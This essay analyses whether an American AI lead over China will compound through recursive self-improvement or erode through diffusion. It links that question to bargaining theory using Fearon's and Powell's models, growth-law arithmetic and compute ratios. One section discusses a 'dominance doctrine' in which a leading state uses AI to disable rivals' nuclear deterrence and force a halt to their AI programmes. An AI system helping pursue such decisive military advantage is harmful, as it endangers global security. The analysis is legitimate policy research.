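# Whether an AI lead compounds or erodes, and how disagreement about it affects bargaining between states

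## Why a bargain today depends on where the lead is heading

The United States and China develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in the world, and in 2026 their governments set up a standing dialogue on the risks. American developers are ahead, though analysts measure the margin in different ways. One view is that a lead in AI grows, because better systems help their owner build still better ones. The opposite view is that it shrinks, because followers can copy what the leader has shown to work. Some analysts think either could happen, depending on how much AI speeds up research and how well the leader keeps its methods secret.

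Two governments could agree on how large the AI lead is today and still disagree about whether it will grow or shrink. That disagreement would affect what each was willing to sign, since a government compares any settlement on offer with what it expects to get by holding out.

### What the two governments might settle

The United States and China have agreed on little so far. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the new dialogue would meet by November ("super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general). The official statements, which ChinaTechNews quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), also provide for a channel for the two countries to tell each other about AI incidents. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the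 November talks to cover good practice in testing advanced models and keeping human judgement in control. Bessent later said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement. None of this limits how fast either country develops AI or determines who gets what from it.

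A larger settlement could take several forms, including a limit on development. In Plan A, a scenario from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, halt frontier development in 2035 once systems match top human experts, and resume in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's study of whether such a pause could hold, describes the checks it would need. Each side would declare its compute (the chips, data centres and power used to train and run AI systems), and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres.

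Instead of halting, the two states could keep to a shared pace. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices for AI chips that would block a large new training run until several states had approved it. Or the two could bargain directly over benefits and control. A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), discusses guarantees that AI development will not significantly change the balance of power among major states. It also discusses a weaker guarantee that would allow the balance to shift but prevent any state's AI from undermining another's nuclear deterrent. The same negotiation could cover money, access to the strongest systems and a say over their use.

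### Three ways to measure a lead

The leader is the state or developer with the most capable AI systems, the follower is the one with the second most capable, and the lead is the leader's advantage over the follower. People express the lead in either capability or months, and the two can move in opposite directions. Gan distinguishes three measures. The *capability gap* is the difference in what the two sides' systems can do at a given moment. The *calendar lag* is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present capability. The *catch-up time* is how long the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

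If capability, measured on some scale, grows by a steady factor of four a year, it doubles every six months, so a follower six months behind faces a twofold capability gap. If progress then speeds up to sixteenfold a year, the same six-month lag becomes a fourfold gap. A follower that cut its lag to three months would still face a twofold gap, and one that cut it only to four months would face a gap of about two and a half, which is larger than before. In general, the gap is *g* raised to the power *L*/12, where *g* is the yearly growth factor and *L* is the lag in months. A claim that the lead is shrinking therefore means little unless it specifies whether the lead is measured in months or in capability.

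It is not obvious whether a government should measure an AI lead by the gap in capability or by the number of months it is ahead. The capability gap seems the better measure if power comes from pitting one side's systems against the other's, as in cyber attack and defence, but months matter more if power comes from having time to use a capability before the rival has it.

Catch-up time can also differ from the lag. In Gan's main case, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that halts. The follower in the model advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, the spread of AI know-how from leader to follower by any route. Diffusion closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the gap narrows, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research.

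If a follower was keeping pace before the halt and its own research runs at constant speed, the ratio of its catch-up time to its calendar lag is (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*, where *u* is its progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. The ratio is close to 1 when there is almost no diffusion, and about 2 when diffusion supplies four-fifths of the follower's progress (*u* = 4).

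The same calendar lag can leave the leader with very different amounts of safety. Gan keeps the lag at six months and varies the follower. A follower that keeps pace entirely through its own research catches up in 6.0 months, and one with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months.

Catch-up time can also fall while both sides' systems stay the same. If both countries paused AI development but kept buying chips, the capability gap would stay fixed while the follower gained compute. A follower that secretly resumed work after one year would need only 8.6 months to reach the leader's level, and after two years only 5.7. These figures describe a scenario and are not evidence about China's actual position, because Gan took the lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgements and fitted the share of diffusion to them.

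A government might expect an AI lead to *compound*, meaning that having the lead makes it grow. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the research better. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* treats this feedback as the main reason an early lead could quickly change the balance of power between states.

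*Erosion* happens when a lead shrinks because the follower gains from the leader's work or progresses faster. The follower may reach a known capability soon after the leader and usually at lower cost (fast following), or train a model on the outputs of the leader's model (distillation). It may also steal the leader's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with enough compute can run. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites analysts who think that espionage alone could make any advantage short-lived. In the bargaining examples below, compounding and erosion refer to the lead in capability.

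### Why expected power sets present terms

The theory that links such forecasts to bargaining comes from the study of war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when an agreement with the same outcome would spare both sides the losses of fighting. He began with what each side could expect if talks failed. In his example, two states have to divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each state $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each state (half of $100, minus $20). Neither will accept an agreement that gives it less than $30, and both are better off with any split that gives each more than $30 than they would be fighting.

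The *bargaining range* is the set of settlements that both sides prefer to no agreement. If state A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> as shares of the stake, the range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>. Its position depends on relative power, and its width depends on the costs of conflict. The same reasoning applies if the alternative to agreement is a costly technological race instead of a war.

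Fearon extended the example to cover power that changes over time. Suppose everyone knows that A's chance of winning will rise after the present period. A will then demand more, up to the most B will accept without fighting. A can promise now not to do this, but no authority can enforce the promise. At most, A can give B everything in the present period, and that may not make up for B's losses in all the later ones. If it doesn't, B does better to fight now.

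In symbols, B fights if δ*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > *c*<sub>B</sub>(1 − δ)², where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and δ is the weight each state gives to the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 and B's cost of war, *c*<sub>B</sub>, is a fifth of one period's stake, a rise in A's chances from 50 to 56 per cent is enough to make B fight. B fights to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A had grown stronger, even if it never expects A to attack. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the further growth of Russian military power. He thinks this fear made them more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

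Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, generalised the result using the amount each side can "lock in" at any moment through war or some other wasteful use of power. Bargaining breaks down when the amount the rising side can lock in grows between rounds by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the whole stake less what the two sides can lock in separately. Fighting destroys a share of everything still to come in Powell's model, but only a fixed amount, once, in Fearon's, so it takes a larger shift to cause war in Powell's. If fighting destroys a fifth of the stake and both sides are very patient, the rising side's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 percentage points before the declining side prefers to fight. If the same change comes slowly, the rising side can avoid war by making small concessions over time.

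A lead that compounds through recursive self-improvement would be a large and rapid shift of this kind, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* warns that the prospect could push rival states to take military action to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful, since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons and many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. But they do not rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The shift might also be hard to see. Gan contrasts his case with Powell's on this point, because during a pause the visible capability gap stays the same while the follower's capacity for a secret advance grows with its compute.

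Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that in Fearon's and Powell's models, a rising state has an interest in keeping the peace so that its relative power can grow. In ordinary diplomacy, it therefore has little reason to sign a long-term division now, unless the terms already reflect the strength it expects to have, whereas the declining state has reason to hurry.

In AI, the leader is the rising side if its lead compounds, and the follower is if the lead erodes. Fearon and Powell assume in these models that both states know which of them is rising. The United States and China may disagree about this, and if each believes it is the rising side, neither will be in a hurry to make a deal.

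### Four pairs of beliefs

A small example shows how much the direction of the lead matters. It assumes a settlement that binds both sides once they sign it, which may not be available. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a study of how the United States could promise not to exploit a decisive AI advantage, finds that this promise is hard to make credible to rivals who are confident that the United States would gain such an advantage and want to use it.

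Let 100 units stand for everything the two sides are bargaining over. On today's balance, the leader would get 60. Later, it would get 90 if its lead compounds or 50 if the lead erodes. Each side loses 5 units by waiting, because racing in the meantime is expensive and dangerous.

The leader expects that waiting will get it its forecast share minus 5, so it won't accept less than that today. If the follower waits, it expects the leader to get the share the follower forecasts and expects to keep the rest, minus 5. It will therefore concede to the leader up to that forecast share plus 5. Each side has two possible forecasts, so there are four combinations.

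| Leader expects | Follower expects | Leader accepts no less than | Follower concedes no more than | Bargaining range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | Compounding | 85 | 95 | 85 to 95 |
| Erosion | Erosion | 45 | 55 | 45 to 55 |
| Erosion | Compounding | 45 | 95 | 45 to 95 |
| Compounding | Erosion | 85 | 55 | None, 30 units short |

If both sides expect the lead to compound, they can settle, but on terms that look harsh given the present balance. The follower gives up at least 85 units, although it is strong enough today to limit the leader to 60, because it expects that it would otherwise give up 90 later and lose another 5 to the delay. If both expect the lead to erode, the leader gives way. It accepts between 45 and 55 units, less than it could claim today, to avoid the decline and the loss from waiting. In both cases the range of possible settlements is 10 units wide, which is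 the sum of what the two sides would lose by waiting. The shared forecast only moves that range up or down.

When the leader expects erosion and the follower expects compounding, each thinks time favours the other. The bargaining range runs from 45 to 95, so nearly any division a mediator might suggest would be better for both than waiting. They could still haggle for a long time, because each would do better if the other did not know how worried it was.

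When the leader expects its lead to compound and the follower expects it to erode, no deal is possible, because the leader will not accept less than 85 and the follower will not concede more than 55. This can happen even when both are sincere and agree exactly on who is ahead today and by how much. Whichever side is wrong will do worse than if it had accepted the other's terms. If the lead compounds, the follower ends up with 5 units (10 minus the 5 lost by waiting), when the leader would have left it 15. If the lead erodes, the leader ends up with 45, when the follower would have conceded 55.

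The figure of 60 does not appear in any of the limits because, with a binding settlement, today's balance matters only by shaping what each side expects. Fixing the shares at today's 60 and 40 has some appeal as a neutral starting point, but in this example both sides would accept it only if the leader expects its lead to erode and the follower expects it to compound. If both expect the lead to compound, the leader rejects the split, and if both expect it to erode, the follower does. If the leader expects compounding and the follower expects erosion, both reject it because each expects to gain from waiting.

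A deal exists if the leader's forecast of its own later share exceeds the follower's forecast of that share by no more than their combined costs of waiting. In the case without a bargaining range, the forecasts are 40 units apart and the combined costs are 10, which leaves a shortfall of 30. The same kind of condition applies to optimism about war. If A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*, there is no bargaining range when *p* + *r* − 1 exceeds their combined costs of fighting. In Fearon's example, two states that are each certain of victory each hold out for $80 of the $100.

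How the costs of waiting are divided affects the terms of a deal, but only their sum matters for whether a deal exists. If waiting costs the leader 2 and the follower 8, the range of acceptable deals when both expect compounding moves from 85–95 to 88–98, which favours the leader because waiting costs it less.

Governments with opposed forecasts can still reach a deal if both expect to lose enough from racing. In the example, the loss would have to reach 20 units a side to cover a difference of 40. Money may be the smaller part of that loss. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, each country gains 1.5 units from mutual restraint compared with racing, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from saved development costs. Gan chose these values rather than estimating them, but they suggest that two governments with opposite views of the lead could still reach a deal if both took the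 danger of a race seriously enough, and that a government which dismissed the danger would see little harm in waiting.

### Forecasts held with less than certainty

Few officials would be certain of either outcome, so their forecasts in a real negotiation would be weighted averages of the two. If the leader gives compounding a probability of 70 per cent, it forecasts 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 50, or 78 units. A follower that gives compounding 30 per cent forecasts 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50, or 62. With waiting costs of 5 each, the leader needs at least 73 and the follower will concede at most 67. There is still no deal, but the gap is 6 units, down from 30 when each side was certain. With waiting costs of 8 each, the leader's minimum and the follower's maximum are both 70, which is then the only possible settlement.

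In this example, the leader gets 40 more units if its lead compounds than if it erodes, so every ten percentage points of disagreement about the chance of compounding moves the two sides' forecasts 4 units apart. With waiting costs of 5 units each, they can therefore disagree by up to 25 points and still settle. The difference between the two outcomes matters as much as the odds. If a compounding lead would bring the leader only 70 units instead of 90, the same estimates of 70 and 30 per cent would yield forecasts of 64 and 56, and the parties could settle anywhere between 59 and 61 with the same waiting costs. A dispute about the trajectory of AI therefore harms a negotiation most when both sides believe that the trajectory will determine nearly all of the outcome.

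In these sums, an expected 78 is worth the same as a guaranteed 78. A government that dislikes gambling with national security would accept somewhat less in return for certainty, and Fearon notes that such risk aversion widens the bargaining range. The sums also leave out agreements whose terms change with how the lead develops.

Fearon gives reasons to doubt that the two sides would bring their forecasts closer by talking. On the strict theory of rationality, two parties with the same information should reach the same estimate, so a lasting difference means that one of them knows something the other does not, or that people are reasoning differently about a complicated matter. Both sources of disagreement are common with AI. A developer knows what its unreleased systems can do and how much they speed up its own research, and its government may know too, while the rival has to guess. Rendall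 and colleagues also observe that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise, so different parties are likely to reach different conclusions about the balance of power.

Private knowledge is hard to share when it affects the terms of a bargain. A leader in AI gains if the follower believes that the lead compounds, whether or not it does, and the follower gains if the leader believes that it erodes. Each therefore has reason to discount what the other claims. Proving a claim can also weaken the side that makes it, as in Fearon's example of the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders were almost sure that they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses and knew more about the quality of its own army. The Russians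 would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had simply announced this, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI leader that wanted to prove that its research was accelerating would face a similar difficulty, since the most convincing evidence might be the methods that the follower would like to copy.

Disagreements that come from reasoning may be even harder to resolve. Fearon argues that if governments revised their estimates of relative power during a crisis, the diplomatic record should show leaders inferring from a rival's firmness that they were less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear example. Leaders often changed their minds about how willing the other side was to fight, but it seems they hardly ever did so about how well it would do in a war.

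## The case that a lead compounds

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself and leave human intelligence far behind. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that a project that pulled ahead of its rivals through such self-improvement might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) defines this as enough superiority to dominate the rest of the world militarily and economically.

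In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If the system devotes a fixed share of its intelligence to improving itself and the resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom's argument, keeps the model but lets resistance rise with intelligence. Growth then approaches a constant rate, so there is no intelligence explosion.

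Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the idea to the United States and China in "The Free World Must Prevail", part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, he expected vastly superhuman systems to follow about a year after artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. During that year, a country a few months ahead could have substantially superhuman systems while its rival had roughly human-level ones. He thought this advantage could be decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons.

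Aschenbrenner also proposed a bargain, which Amadori and colleagues quote. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it should offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on who may build such systems. He hoped this would prevent a last-ditch attack. But Fearon's model shows that a declining state has most reason to fight before its rival is far ahead, and under this plan China would have no offer for most of that time.

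Amadori and colleagues call such views the *dominance doctrine*. Its first claim is that once AI systems do most AI research, gaps between developers can only widen, so even a small lead becomes impossible to close. Its second is that the leader can turn its advantage into military superiority and use that to stop every other AI programme. Both claims depend on the leader keeping control of its own systems, and many people who expect equally fast progress doubt that it would.

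### Three loops

The case for compounding rests on three feedback loops, which can run at the same time. In the first, AI systems do AI research. A developer trains a model that can do research tasks and runs many copies of it. The copies find more efficient algorithms, write better code or produce better training data, which the developer uses to train a successor. If the successor is more capable or needs less compute to run, the developer gets better or more research from the same chips, and the process repeats.

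Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, concentrate on software because a developer can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, while new chips and data centres take years. They estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range from 2 million to 200 million. That compute can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day, and in one set of tests models used about half a million tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours. The estimate divides the first figure by the second and assumes that systems as good as top experts would cost no more to run than today's. Chan and colleagues think the gains so far are too small for the loop of AI improving AI to sustain itself, though newer systems are probably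 getting close.

In the second loop, more compute lets a developer run more experiments, the experiments turn up better algorithms, and better algorithms get more out of the compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American developer of the Claude models, relies mostly on this loop. It argues that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage" and from there into a durable lead in AI, and that the loop will tighten as AI systems do more of the research.

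A shortage of compute could stop the first loop without stopping the second. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines what happens if compute and research labour are complements, so that extra researchers achieve little without extra chips for their experiments. In that case, self-improvement fizzles out, but a developer with more chips can still run more experiments than its rival. A compute bottleneck would therefore make an intelligence explosion less likely while still favouring the side with more compute.

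In the third loop, the best models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute to train the next models. Anthropic credits American developers with a "colossal capital advantage" over Chinese ones and expects the most capable models to attract the most customers, but it allows that cheap Chinese systems that are nearly as good could win much of the world market. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, points out that nobody can say how long revenue will keep up with the cost of ever larger systems.

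### The compute figures

Anthropic puts American systems at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In support, it cites an analysis of the product roadmaps of Nvidia, the American chip designer, and Huawei, the Chinese technology company. The projected total computing power of the chips Huawei produces is 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also cites a study's estimate that if the United States tightened its restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

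Neither figure measures the present ratio between the two countries. The roadmap comparison covers what one company on each side plans to make, not what developers there can use. It leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon make, which would widen the American advantage, and the American chips that Chinese developers smuggle in or rent in foreign data centres, which would narrow it. The 11-to-1 ratio compares whole countries, but under a policy that Anthropic was still asking Washington to adopt in May 2026.

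### The growth law of self-improvement

Economists' models of research give the first loop a simple mathematical form. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives it by assuming that AI does all the research. Let *S* be the quality of a developer's software, measured by how much research work it gets from each unit of compute, and let *C* be the developer's compute. Its research labour is then *S* times *C*. If *a* is the return to research effort and *b* measures how much harder new ideas become as software improves, the law is:

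growth rate of *S* = *k* × *S*<sup>*a* − *b*</sup> × *C*<sup>*a*</sup>

The growth rate here is proportional, like an interest rate, and *k* is a constant. When *S* doubles, so does the research labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*a*</sup>. Ideas have also become harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2<sup>*b*</sup>. Growth accelerates if *a* is greater than *b*, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if *b* is greater. With *a* − *b* = 0.2, each doubling of *S* raises the growth rate by about 15 per cent, so the next doubling takes about 87 per cent as long.

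Chan and colleagues use a larger difference between *a* and *b*, 0.39. They average historical estimates from three areas of AI research to get 1.40 for *a* and 1.01 for *b*, so each doubling raises the growth rate by 31 per cent. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. With a difference of 0.2, the same acceleration would take about 31 months.

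The evidence for these values is thin. In two of the three areas, the 90 per cent interval for the ratio of *a* to *b* extends below 1, where growth would slow down. The data also come from years in which compute was growing quickly, so the estimates may credit researchers with some progress that came from chips. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise the ratio. The value of 1.40 for *a* also looks high, since it means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress. Ord describes *a* as at most 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If *a* were 1 and the ratio stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take 23 months instead of 17.

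When *a* exceeds *b*, the law also implies that *S* becomes infinite on a definite date, which is 19 months from the start with Chan and colleagues' values. No real process can become infinite, so the law can at best describe part of the path. Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes some minimum time, growth can still be faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

### Two developers on the same law

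Whether self-improvement widens a lead also depends on how the follower improves. Suppose two developers follow this same law with equal, constant compute and no contact with each other, and one is six months ahead. Each developer's speed depends only on the quality of its own software, so the follower repeats the leader's history six months late. The lag stays at six months for as long as the law holds.

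This is true for any values of *a* and *b*, and it would be true even if progress jumped at some threshold. If the leader's systems could suddenly do all its research, the leader would speed up sharply, but the follower would get the same boost six months later. The dominance doctrine's claim that any small lead becomes insurmountable is therefore wrong for identical developers if the lead is measured in months.

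The claim is much stronger when the lead is measured in capability. If *a* exceeds *b*, the ratio between the two developers' software grows without limit. Ord lists this among the dangers of self-improvement, because a rival only a few months behind could find itself in a winner-takes-all contest. But the ratio grows only if growth is faster than exponential. Under exponential growth, which Amadori and colleagues say the doctrine expects, the leader stays ahead by the same multiple and only the absolute difference widens.

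If compute grows over time for both developers, the lag in months shrinks. The follower reaches each level of software later than the leader did, so it has more chips at that level and advances from it faster. The lag grows only if the follower advances more slowly from a given level than the leader did, for example because it has less compute.

The table compares these cases after one year, using the values from Chan and colleagues. In each case, the developers start six months apart, with a roughly twofold capability gap. "Research capacity" means *C*<sup>*a*</sup>, the contribution of compute to the speed of research.

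| Compute | Calendar lag after a year | Capability gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal and constant | 6 months | About 5-fold |
| Equal, with research capacity doubling over the year | 2.7 months | About 35-fold |
| Constant, with the follower at half the leader's speed | 12 months | About 13-fold |

The case with the smallest lag in months has the largest gap in capability, because growing compute speeds up progress for everyone in the race. This pattern doesn't depend on the 35-fold figure, which is fragile because the leader in that case is within a month of the date when the law breaks down.

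### Where a longer lead would come from

The same reasoning can be used to test Anthropic's forecast of 12 to 24 months, for which the paper gives no calculation. The test assumes that the 11-to-1 compute advantage holds, that nothing leaks from leader to follower, and that compute on both sides grows fourfold a year, the rate Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs over the past decade. For values of *a* between 0.5 and 1.4, a six-month lag then grows to 16 to 20 months after two years, which is within Anthropic's range.

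The lead would not keep growing at that pace. If compute grows fourfold a year, a follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had about 21 months earlier. Once the follower is also 21 months behind in software, it reaches each level of software with the same amount of compute the leader had at that level, so the lag stops growing. A constant ratio of compute therefore leads to a roughly constant lag in months. For the lead to keep lengthening, the ratio would have to keep rising, as it does in the Huawei projection.

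The initial lead adds little to the later one. If *a* is 1, the six-month lag grows to about 19 months after two years, but two developers that started level would be about 17 months apart by then. Nearly all of the lead comes from the advantage in chips. Measured in months, then, Anthropic's argument is mainly that an advantage in compute produces a lead. The lead compounds only if it also brings the leader more compute, which would have to happen through the third loop, where better models bring in revenue that pays for chips.

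A leader might also be faster because its research loop is stronger for other reasons, such as better tools or better-organised research. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models closed laboratories that share little with each other. In its example, each improvement at the leading laboratory initially leads to another of equal size, while each improvement at the other two leads to a smaller one, and the leader's advantage grows gradually over successive rounds. The paper assumes this difference in strength, however, and gives no reason to expect the present leader to have the stronger loop.

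All of these calculations leave out diffusion, which Anthropic itself thinks is part of the reason why Chinese developers have stayed so close.

### Why a few months might be enough

The argument for a decisive advantage requires only that the lead be long enough to use. The lead doesn't have to grow in months, because a fixed lag covers more progress as research accelerates. In Gan's model, going from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed, and the second half of the progress happens in the last three months. A follower three months behind on the same path is therefore only halfway when the leader finishes.

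A lead of a given length spans more generations of systems as each round of improvement gets shorter. A six-month lead amounts to one generation if a round takes six months, but six generations if a round takes one month. In the second case, the follower may be defending itself against systems unlike any it has built.

Anthropic says that a government could, within weeks, field a new AI capability for finding software vulnerabilities, selecting targets or coordinating drone swarms. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners in April 2026, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had reached that level first, the Chinese government could have used the model to penetrate American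 infrastructure. The example supports the view that a short lead has value in cyber security, although the Firefox result also shows that a defender can use the time to repair its systems.

The dominance doctrine goes much further. According to Amadori and colleagues, its adherents expect the leader to gain capabilities such as cyber attacks that disable a rival's means of retaliation and missile defences good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. The leader could then force other states to stop developing AI, by threat or by attack. That would end the race, so the length of the lead would no longer matter.

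The argument's weak point is the time it takes to build things. Chan and colleagues accept that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, "such as in cyberspace". But they note that even systems superior to people in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and specialised materials need supply chains. Aschenbrenner's answer was that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors, but that requires an industrial transformation as well as a software one. A lead of a few months could plausibly decide a cyber conflict, but it is much less clear that it would give a state time to build a missile shield before its rival caught up or attacked.

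### A lead that depends on policy

Anthropic's current position is more conditional than the dominance doctrine and some of the company's own earlier claims. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck, reported by TechCrunch, in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards. In its 2026 paper, Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line and describes a continuing contest for advantage.

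It sets out two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, blocked Chinese access to restricted chips in foreign data centres, tightened controls on chipmaking equipment, and prevented Chinese developers from distilling American models. American systems are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. The lead also attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI and so reinforce the lead. In the second scenario, the loopholes remain or Washington sells China more chips, and Chinese developers are only a few months behind. China might then gain the advantage by adopting slightly weaker systems faster across its economy and armed forces.

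ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, a scathing response to the paper, likened Anthropic's writing on China to religious dogma and accused the company of ignoring contrary evidence. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it competes with the developers whose access to chips and models it wants to restrict. Neither point refutes the argument about compute, which yields roughly the lead Anthropic forecasts if the 11-to-1 ratio is right and no chips or model capabilities leak. But those conditions are demanding, and the paper's own account of smuggling and distillation suggests that the world was far from meeting them in 2026.

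On this view, forecasting the lead partly means forecasting American policy. A Chinese official could accept all three loops and still expect the lead to erode, because he thinks smuggling will continue or a future president will sell more chips. An American official who accepted the same theory but expected strict enforcement would expect the lead to compound. Anthropic thinks that talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage, and that democracies need a lead to get favourable terms. That gives Washington a reason to build up its lead before it bargains, but it gives Beijing no reason to concede anything in the meantime unless Beijing believes the restrictions will hold.

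## The case that a lead erodes

People who expect an AI lead to erode can accept most of the argument about compute, including that the leader may well have more chips and money and that its systems may speed up its research. They still expect the follower to stay close, because reaching a capability costs much less once someone else has it.

### Why following costs less

A developer trying to build a new capability doesn't know which methods will work, so it pays for failed experiments and disappointing training runs. A follower knows that the capability is possible and often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, so it can avoid many of the dead ends. It may also be able to train on the output of the leader's model.

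The follower also buys later, when the price has fallen. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of software that classifies photographs. Training it to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips became cheaper and algorithms improved.

Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, guessed that the leader pays 10 or even 100 times as much as a developer that arrives weeks or months later. He made the guess in the Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 podcast *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, where he put American spending at over a trillion dollars a year and Chinese spending at 50 to 80 billion. Those totals are a poor measure of the cost of leading because they include spending on data centres that also serve customers.

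The usual example of an eroding lead is the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that DeepSeek spent $6 million on training to match OpenAI's o1 model, while American competitors spent roughly $100 million. The paper adds that DeepSeek's full development cost was probably much higher.

### A worked example

Suppose a leader trains a model with 100 units of compute, and the compute needed to match that model falls threefold a year. A follower would need 33 units after one year, 11 after two and fewer than 4 after three. If the follower has 9 units, it can match the model after 26 months without buying more chips. If its compute also grows fourfold a year, it can match the model after 12 months.

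In general, the wait in years is ln *R* / ln(*e* × *c*), where *R* is the ratio of the leader's original compute to the follower's. Each year, the compute requirement falls by a factor of *e* and the follower's compute grows by a factor of *c*. The table gives the wait for the main estimates of *e*, again for a follower that starts with an eleventh of the leader's compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Wait if the follower's compute is constant | Wait if it grows fourfold a year |
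|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 26 months | 12 months |
| 6-fold | 16 months | 9 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 8 months |
| 20-fold | 10 months | 7 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 5 months |

The last column gives the calendar lag at which the two developers settle if the leader's compute also grows fourfold a year. Without diffusion, the lag would settle at about 21 months, so even the lowest estimate of falling costs removes almost half of it. The choice between estimates matters less than their spread suggests, because raising the estimate from 3-fold to 60-fold shortens the lag only from 12 months to 5.

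### How fast the price falls

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used 1,324 scores from 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. Its main estimate is a sixfold fall each year, with a range from 2-fold to 50-fold, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Two other methods in the same study gave 10-fold and 20-fold falls.

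The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, published a still higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The author, Aaron Scher, set out to measure how much less compute a follower needs to match an earlier model. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, he found the first model to reach that score and every later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The compute needed fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold. After considering other evidence, Scher estimated an overall rate of 20-fold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 200-fold.

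As a check, Scher compared two models from the Chinese Qwen series. The later one came out seven and a half months after the earlier one, did better on tests and used about a tenth of the training compute, a reduction of about 40-fold a year. But results for individual scores on the index ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, so the method is very sensitive to a few models.

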